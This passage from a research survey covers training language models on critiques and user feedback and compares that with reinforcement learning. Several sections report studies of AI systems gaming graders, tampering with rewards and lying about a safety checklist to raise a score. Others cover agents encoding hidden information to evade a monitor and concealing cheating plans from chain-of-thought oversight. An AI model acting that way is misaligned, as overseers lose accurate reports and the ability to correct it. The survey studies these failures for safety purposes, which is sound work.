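$$r(y')+0.2\,r_{\text{verdict}}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{I}}\,\|\,\pi\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{I}}$ is the critic at the end of the first stage. The last two terms keep the critic from losing its judgement while it learns to give useful advice. The method needs no stronger model to write critiques, but it does need known answers during training.

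The table shows results for a writer and critic that both started from Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives the writer's accuracy after revision, in percent, with the accuracy of the critic's verdicts in brackets. CTRL is an earlier method that bases the critic's reward only on the writer's results.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on critiques | 51.8 (67.6) | 78.8 (79.4) | 59.5 (68.7) |
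| CTRL | 53.9 (71.4) | 81.4 (83.4) | 65.0 (71.7) |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 (85.2) | 87.7 (90.4) | 65.8 (78.1) |

The headline gain of 9.0 points is the average improvement over having no critic. The average lead over CTRL is 3.9 points, and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it is less than one. Such a small difference on AQuA means little, because replacing the first reward with the second in the final stage lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy there by 2.8 points, although the two rewards set the same goal.

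A writer can know that a draft is wrong without knowing how to correct it, and better verdicts improved the revisions only modestly. On MATH, the first stage raised the smaller critic's verdict accuracy from 66.5% to 78.7%, but the accuracy of the revisions rose from 44.2% to 45.9%.

Caddle, a method presented in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (October 2026), produced a much larger gain on a different kind of task. It trains a critic to advise an agent while the agent works. The critic's reward depends on how well a frozen base model does on the task after reading the advice. A critic with 4 billion parameters raised the success rate of a base model of the same size by 25.3 percentage points on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The critic also helped base models that weren't used in its training, including the much larger Kimi K3.

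Caddle relies on task outcomes alone, which Xi and colleagues had found insufficient. Timing may explain the difference, because Caddle's critic gives advice during a task, when there is no finished answer to spoil. But on tasks that a model can solve in one pass, outcome rewards can also teach the critic to write out the whole solution for the base model to copy, which is a demonstration rather than a critique.

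### Corrections in ordinary conversations

Users often criticize answers without being asked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined 300 chatbot conversations that each had more than one user message. They removed the offensive and non-English ones, which left 223. Of these, 77 contained feedback, for a total of 101 comments. Only 18 comments explained what was wrong or how to fix it. The others rephrased the request (37), asked for something the answer lacked (24), said only that the answer was wrong (13) or expressed approval (9). About two-thirds of the million conversations in the full collection were too short to contain feedback.

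Automatic extraction added noise. A language model marked 134 passages in the sample as feedback, but only 58 matched the human annotations, and it missed 43 other comments that the annotators had marked. The team then ran it on the full collection and obtained about 174,000 comments.

Training on this data helped, but the feedback probably contributed little. GPT-4 preferred a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 8,400 praised answers to the original model 78% of the time. It preferred a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen chats to the original 75% of the time. Adding answers that had drawn complaints raised the preference rate by another one to three points. The training used the comments only to sort answers into good and bad, so it didn't test what a model could learn from what the comments said.

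Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint together, and then trained a model on the rewrites. Including the complaint helped on MTBench, a set of short questions, but not on WildBench, whose tasks are longer and more complex.

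One reason may be that many users were adding a wish that their request hadn't mentioned, which a model can't learn to anticipate from the request. In a comparison of the rewrites, a reward model preferred the one based on the complaint 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the judges for the poor results. They first removed comments that reflected one person's wishes, such as a complaint that a pasta recipe wasn't vegan. Only 47.9% of comments remained. They then had models revise faulty answers with and without a comment. Some of the answers came from real conversations, and others contained errors that the team had planted. The table shows the percentage of revisions that fixed the fault:

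| Faults and reviser | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 89 |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26 | 53 |

The team then looked at planted faults that a model fixed only when given the comment. A stronger Gemini model compared the revisions written with and without the comment, but did not see the comment itself. It chose the corrected revision 81% of the time when Qwen had written both, but only 55% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had. For real faults, the figures were 54% and 34%. An evaluation that relies on such a judge can therefore show no benefit from feedback that helped.

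The results for real conversations are less reliable. A model judged whether each revision had addressed the comment, which favours revisions written using the comment. Its judgments also agreed poorly with a human annotator's (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted faults). The study shows that comments can improve a second draft, but it didn't train a model on them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the extraction step. A user's next message that is unrelated to the answer should barely change the probabilities that their self-distillation compares, so it should have little effect on training.

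### Missed flaws, invented flaws and bad remedies

A critique can fail in three ways, which have different effects on training. Suppose the post says that the dog is staying for a week:

- **The critic misses a flaw.** It approves a summary that says "a month". The error stays, and any method that trains on approved answers will reinforce it.
- **The critic invents a flaw.** It objects that the post never mentions a lease, although it does. A writer that complies will delete a correct and important detail.
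- **The critic prescribes a bad remedy.** It notices that "a month" is wrong but tells the writer to say "a fortnight". The revision replaces one error with another.

Checking the revision against a known answer would reveal the damage in all three cases, but ILF's yes/no question would not, because a revision that follows a bad critique still passes.

The AQuA results show that criticism can make a model less accurate. With a critic trained by supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter writer's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 59.5%, a net loss of ten correct answers across 254 questions. With a critic trained by repeated filtering and fine-tuning, as in STaR, the net loss was 14. Xi and colleagues had trained the writer to follow critiques faithfully, so it had little protection against mistaken ones.

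The damage grows as the writer improves, as in repeated refinement, because more of its answers start out right and can be made wrong. One remedy is to train the writer to use criticism more selectively. *ReCrit* (2026) does this for scientific questions by training on how the answer changes after a critique. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5%. GRPO reached 40.5% and Critique-GRPO 41.7%, which suggests that training a model to answer well doesn't by itself teach it when to change its answer.

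The earlier training experiments with weaker critiques, such as bare verdicts or Llama 2's judgements, varied the amount of detail or the choice of critic. To measure how many false critiques a method can tolerate, researchers would have to corrupt different known shares of the critiques and train the same model on each resulting dataset.

### Why a model overlooks its own mistakes

Some of a model's mistakes are slips, such as a miscopied digit, which the model can often catch on a second reading. Others come from gaps in what it has learned. If a model has learned that a library function sorts in ascending order when it sorts in descending order, it will write the wrong program and then approve it, and a critic built from the same model will have learned the same error.

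Repeated self-critique therefore has diminishing returns. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, half because of slips and half because of gaps, and self-critique corrects 80% of the slips and 10% of the gaps. Eleven errors remain, nine of them from gaps. A second round at the same rates would correct only two or three more.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of shared blind spots. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen, where only one revision in each pair had fixed the planted fault. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time for faults it could fix without a comment, and 72.2% of the time for faults where it needed the comment. However, some faults may be harder for any model to fix or judge, which would produce the same pattern.

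Self-critique still has some value, because recognizing an error can be easier than avoiding it. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticizing their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer obvious faults. But with roughly the same amount of computation, revising a summary using the best of several self-critiques did only about as well as writing several summaries and keeping the best.

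Using more copies of a model doesn't solve the problem. Tayal and colleagues report that models with the same biases tend to agree on mistakes when they debate, and that debate doesn't consistently beat simpler single-model methods. A separately trained critic can do better, as can a tool that supplies information the model lacks, such as a test result or a retrieved document. The survey notes that these tools add delay and infrastructure, and work only where there is something to check against. A test suite also covers only the cases its author thought of, so a model that writes its own tests may leave out the case it misunderstands.

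Outside information can also help during training, so that the critic needs no tool later. In Critique-RL, the writer and critic start from the same model, but training with known answers raised the larger critic's verdict accuracy on MATH to 85.2%, compared with 67.6% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The model could evidently learn to detect many of the errors it had missed.

### Feedback meant to mislead

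Some users give feedback to make a model behave worse. Liu and colleagues found that people often praised a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to continue. The requests that drew praise were also slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. Training on all praised answers would reinforce the chatbot's tendency to comply with requests it should refuse.

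Training can spread the effect of a misleading comment to every user. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting how much any one user's comments count and by testing each new version of the model on a fixed set of requests. If they record which comments went into each version, they can also remove the harmful ones and retrain.

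## Is imitating corrected answers safer than maximising a reward?

Scheurer and colleagues hoped that ILF would be both safer and more informative than RLHF. They worried about reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers would reject. A model might repeat users' opinions back to them because raters like agreement. In an extreme case, it might hack a data centre to raise its own reward.

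Their argument starts from the ambiguity of rewards, which a critique avoids by stating the change the person wants. Fine-tuning then trains the policy to imitate a particular corrected text, whereas reinforcement learning reinforces anything that raises the reward, so imitation should be harder to game. In the dog example, a policy trained by ILF gains nothing from inventing leases, as long as its targets mention only obstacles that appear in the posts.

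Researchers disagreed in 2023 about whether supervised fine-tuning was safer than reinforcement learning. The team argued only that ILF would share any advantages of supervised fine-tuning, along with its risks.

### Choosing the best refinement brings back a reward

ILF already contains a reward, because a yes/no score decides which of five refinements becomes the training target. A refinement that repeats the critic's words without fixing the fault may get a high score, and fine-tuning will then teach the policy to write that way. A single round limits the damage, because the policy can only imitate texts that the refinement model wrote, and picking the best of five shifts the distribution of those texts by a KL divergence of about 0.81 nats.

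Repeating the process weakens this limit. Suppose a policy imitates the selected answers perfectly, and the same judge then picks the best of five new answers from that policy. Ignoring what the critiques add, two rounds are equivalent to best-of-25 sampling and three rounds to best-of-125. Three rounds shift the distribution by 3.84 nats, more than the 3.17 nats of best-of-64.

New critiques can counteract this pressure. If the policy starts inventing leases, a person who reads the new drafts can object. But the protection comes from the new human judgement, which developers who use RLHF can also get by collecting votes on the policy's latest answers.

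Training may also go further than the corrected answers, depending on the objective. Some methods use DPO on pairs in which the corrected answer beats the draft, as Hu and colleagues did. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, work out where such training leads. If $\pi^-$ writes the drafts, $\pi^+$ writes the corrected answers and $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty, the optimal policy is

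$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi^-(y\mid x)^{1-\beta}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$ this is $\pi^+$, the same target as fine-tuning on the corrected answers. With $\beta=1/2$ it is proportional to $(\pi^+)^2/\pi^-$, which exaggerates the correction. Suppose 60% of drafts contain an emoji and 20% of corrected answers do. If we treat answers with and without an emoji as the only two kinds, the optimal policy uses an emoji 4% of the time. That may be harmless for emojis, but a correction that made answers shorter would be exaggerated in the same way. This supports the claim that imitation goes no further than the corrected answers, but only for plain fine-tuning.

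### A small change can still be harmful

A small KL divergence from the starting policy doesn't show that a method is safe, because it measures the size of a change and not whether the change is good. ILF moved GPT-3 by only 1.10 nats on a rough measurement, but a model that goes from cheating in 5% of its answers to cheating in 50% may have moved by as little as 0.83 nats.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) compares two ways to limit how much a model exploits the grader during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. With neither in place, the model exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases under the system prompt that matched its training. A stronger KL penalty reduced the exploitation, but mostly by preventing useful changes, since accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. The paper's own regularizer, an extra term in the training objective, cut exploitation to almost zero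 under all four system prompts tested and kept most of the accuracy gain. Developers may therefore be able to reduce exploitation without giving up reinforcement learning.

### Imitation can teach a model to cheat

Expert iteration trains by imitation, so it should be fairly safe if the argument for ILF is right. Denison and colleagues (2024) used it to train a model on a series of tasks it could game, beginning with flattery. They found that this training could generalize to reward tampering, in which a model edits the code that computes its own reward.

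In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with GPT-4o mini and added a step that resembles ILF. In the plain version, the model made one attempt at each task, and the team fine-tuned it on the attempts that earned enough reward. In the other version, a model that failed received its score, wrote a reflection on how to do better and tried again, up to five attempts in all. The team trained only on the successful attempt. Both versions had the same budget of generated text.

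In one task, the model was asked whether its user had completed a safety checklist before an expensive experiment. In one transcript, it honestly reported that some items were unfinished and received a low score. It then reflected, planned to deceive the user and reported that everything was done. Fine-tuning on successful attempts would teach the model to tell this lie on its first attempt.

Plain expert iteration never led to reward tampering, while expert iteration with reflection led to it in two of three runs, though very rarely. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training, since two of the runs with reflection produced enough successful attempts to train on all four tasks, compared with one of the plain runs.

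Even without any training, reflection also helped models find ways to cheat. GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts at another version of the checklist task. When it could reflect and retry, it cheated in 2% of trials, and more capable models cheated in up to 97%. Critiques are useful partly because they lead a model to answers it would rarely produce by itself, and some of those answers may be dishonest.

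These experiments show that imitation offers little protection when the rule for selecting answers rewards the wrong thing. They don't show that ILF with honest critics would have the same effect, because the model wrote its own criticism to raise a score and could earn a high score only by cheating. A person reading the false checklist report would presumably have objected.

Imitation may carry another risk even if nobody rewards cheating. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) argued that a model trained to predict text might predict what an AI system would write, and that this system might be malicious. ILF is exposed to this risk because a model writes its training targets. Scheurer and colleagues suggested asking for refinements that look human and ranking them by how human they seem, but this adds another measure on which a refinement could score well without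 being any safer. The concern is based on reasoning about what such models might do, and it is harder to test than reward hacking.

### When the author and the judge are the same model

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested whether a model can satisfy a critic without writing better. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model commented on a college application essay and marked it out of 10, and another copy rewrote it. They did this with 23 essays. Three human annotators then marked each version using the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence.

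With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's marks rose well above the annotators', and the annotators' marks fell in the last round. Both sets of marks kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. For depth, detail and style, the annotators thought the essays stopped improving after the first rewrite or got worse.

When the same model marked each essay without seeing the earlier exchange, its marks stayed close to the annotators', so being a language model does not by itself explain the judge's high marks. The gap between the judge's marks and the annotators' was statistically significant only when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier versions. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same context make the same mistakes about quality. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the annotators' marks for its essays rose in the later rounds.

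A developer who fine-tuned a model on the highest-marked essays would be training it to please the judge. The developer could guard against this by having the judge assess each refinement without seeing the earlier exchange, but ILF's yes/no question can't be asked without the critique. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of comments from that of rewards, because the author saw both the judge's marks and its comments.

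Feedback from tools can be misleading too. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report on agents that repeatedly revised code using the results of running it. The measured score improved but performance on the real task didn't in 73.8% of the optimizations on KernelBench (code for graphics processors) and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench (algorithm problems). As a possible remedy, the team proposes a self-critique step triggered at random or by a large jump in the score.

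None of these studies directly compares critique-based training with reward-based training. That would require training the same model both ways, with the same fallible judge, and counting how often each version cheated. No such experiment from 2025 or 2026 has been found. The closest is Luo and colleagues' comparison of feedback conditioning with GRPO, in which the critic gave the GRPO model higher scores although the two models were about equally accurate.

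### Approving a step before seeing its result

A critic can't correct a flaw that nobody has noticed. Scheurer and colleagues acknowledged that ILF shares this problem with RLHF, and suggested that AI assistants could help people write critiques. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead try to remove the incentive for multi-step cheating, where an early action makes a later reward easier to earn, so that overseers don't have to detect it.

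Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action if it leads to more reward over the whole task. Under myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), the agent in state $s_i$ chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a).$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

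In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A model judged whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA agent trained on the same scores and differed only in that its choice of tests got no credit for the program's later success. It earned less reward but wrote better programs.

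In another experiment, an agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning rarely triggered the monitor but made better decisions than were possible without knowing the nationality. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.

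Both agents maximized a reward, so replacing rewards with imitation can't explain the difference. The difference came from whether an action earned credit for its later consequences. The team confirmed this with a version of MONA in which a frozen model made the loan decision and the result determined the approval reward. The agent again hid nationality in the tone of its summaries.

The same distinction applies to critiques. A person who reads an agent's tests and comments that they are too easy expresses disapproval before the program exists. A comment based on the program's final score would give the agent a reason to write easy tests. Scheurer and colleagues argued that ILF supervises the process because critiques guide what each training step teaches. In the sense relevant here, that is true only if neither the critique nor the selection of refinements depends on the outcome.

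MONA doesn't help with cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that returns the expected test results. Writing a summary is also a single step, so MONA doesn't make ILF safer for summarisation. MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, and their experiments are deliberately artificial. In the programming task, for example, they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

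### Corrections that spread too far

Even an honest and accurate critique can change more than the critic intended. Stephan and colleagues call it overgeneralization when a model applies a comment where it doesn't belong. One of their examples is "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that learns this should still use emojis in messages to friends.

Their method, Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), turns one comment into a small training set:

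1. GPT-4 writes prompts to which the comment applies, such as requests for an email to a boss.
2. It also writes prompts that look similar but to which the comment doesn't apply. The team adds unrelated prompts from an existing dataset.
3. The model answers all the prompts, then revises its answers to the relevant ones in line with the comment.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers and to keep its original answers everywhere else.

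The loss function has one term for each kind of prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{relevant})+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated})+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{similar}),$$

where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and the coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly training preserves the original behaviour.

The team tested 100 comments on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In the table, adherence measures how much better the new answers follow the comment where it applies, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spillover is the average size of the change where the comment doesn't apply, so lower is better. The overall score is the average of adherence and one minus spillover.

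| Method | Adherence | Spillover | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on revised and original answers | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

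Fine-tuning on revised answers is the method closest to ILF. It had about half the spillover of DPO and better adherence, which gives some support to the idea that imitation is the more restrained way to train. But C3PO had even less spillover with a DPO objective, because it also trained on examples of what should stay the same. ILF's training data contains no such examples unless developers add them.

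The results depend on how GPT-4 interpreted the scope of each comment. A user who doesn't want emojis in emails to a boss may not want them in emails to clients either, and the comment alone doesn't make this clear. The spillover score also measures only the quality that the comment was about, so it wouldn't have shown whether training on the emoji comment made the model worse at arithmetic.

One user may give many comments, so the team also tried adding together the weight changes learned from two comments. Across ten pairs, adherence and spillover stayed almost the same. This is encouraging for personal preferences, but it doesn't show what happens with hundreds of comments or with comments that conflict. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* examines the related question of how far behaviour learned under one system prompt carries over to others.

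### Should critics comment on the model's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A critic who read it could catch an answer that was right for the wrong reasons. But overseers also use the chain of thought to monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that this is easier when a model that intends to cheat says so. Penalising the model for saying so may teach it to cheat without stating its intention.

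OpenAI says it has seen this happen, and it has a policy against grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. But it discovered that automated graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in how well overseers could monitor these models, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with this analysis. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This documentation could record what the graders can read.

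When a model trains on critiques, hiding its reasoning from the critic may not stop the critiques from changing that reasoning. SDPO's updates, for example, cover every token the student wrote, including the reasoning, so a comment on the final answer can change how the model reasons. Self-distillation can also make a model express less doubt, as described earlier, which would deprive an overseer of a useful warning sign. ILF raises a similar problem if the training target includes reasoning, because the refinement model wrote that reasoning after reading the critic's objection. Developers could keep the policy's original reasoning and train only on the corrected answer, but the reasoning and the answer might then contradict each other.

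A model may also conceal its reasoning when nobody penalizes it for being open. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still left nationality out of its summaries and encoded it in other ways. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

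Developers can still have critics read the chain of thought, provided they don't train on the comments. If a critic finds a plan to cheat, the developers can stop the run or fix the task that rewarded cheating. But restarting until the critic finds nothing still applies some selection pressure, because the run they keep may be one in which the model cheats without writing down its plan.
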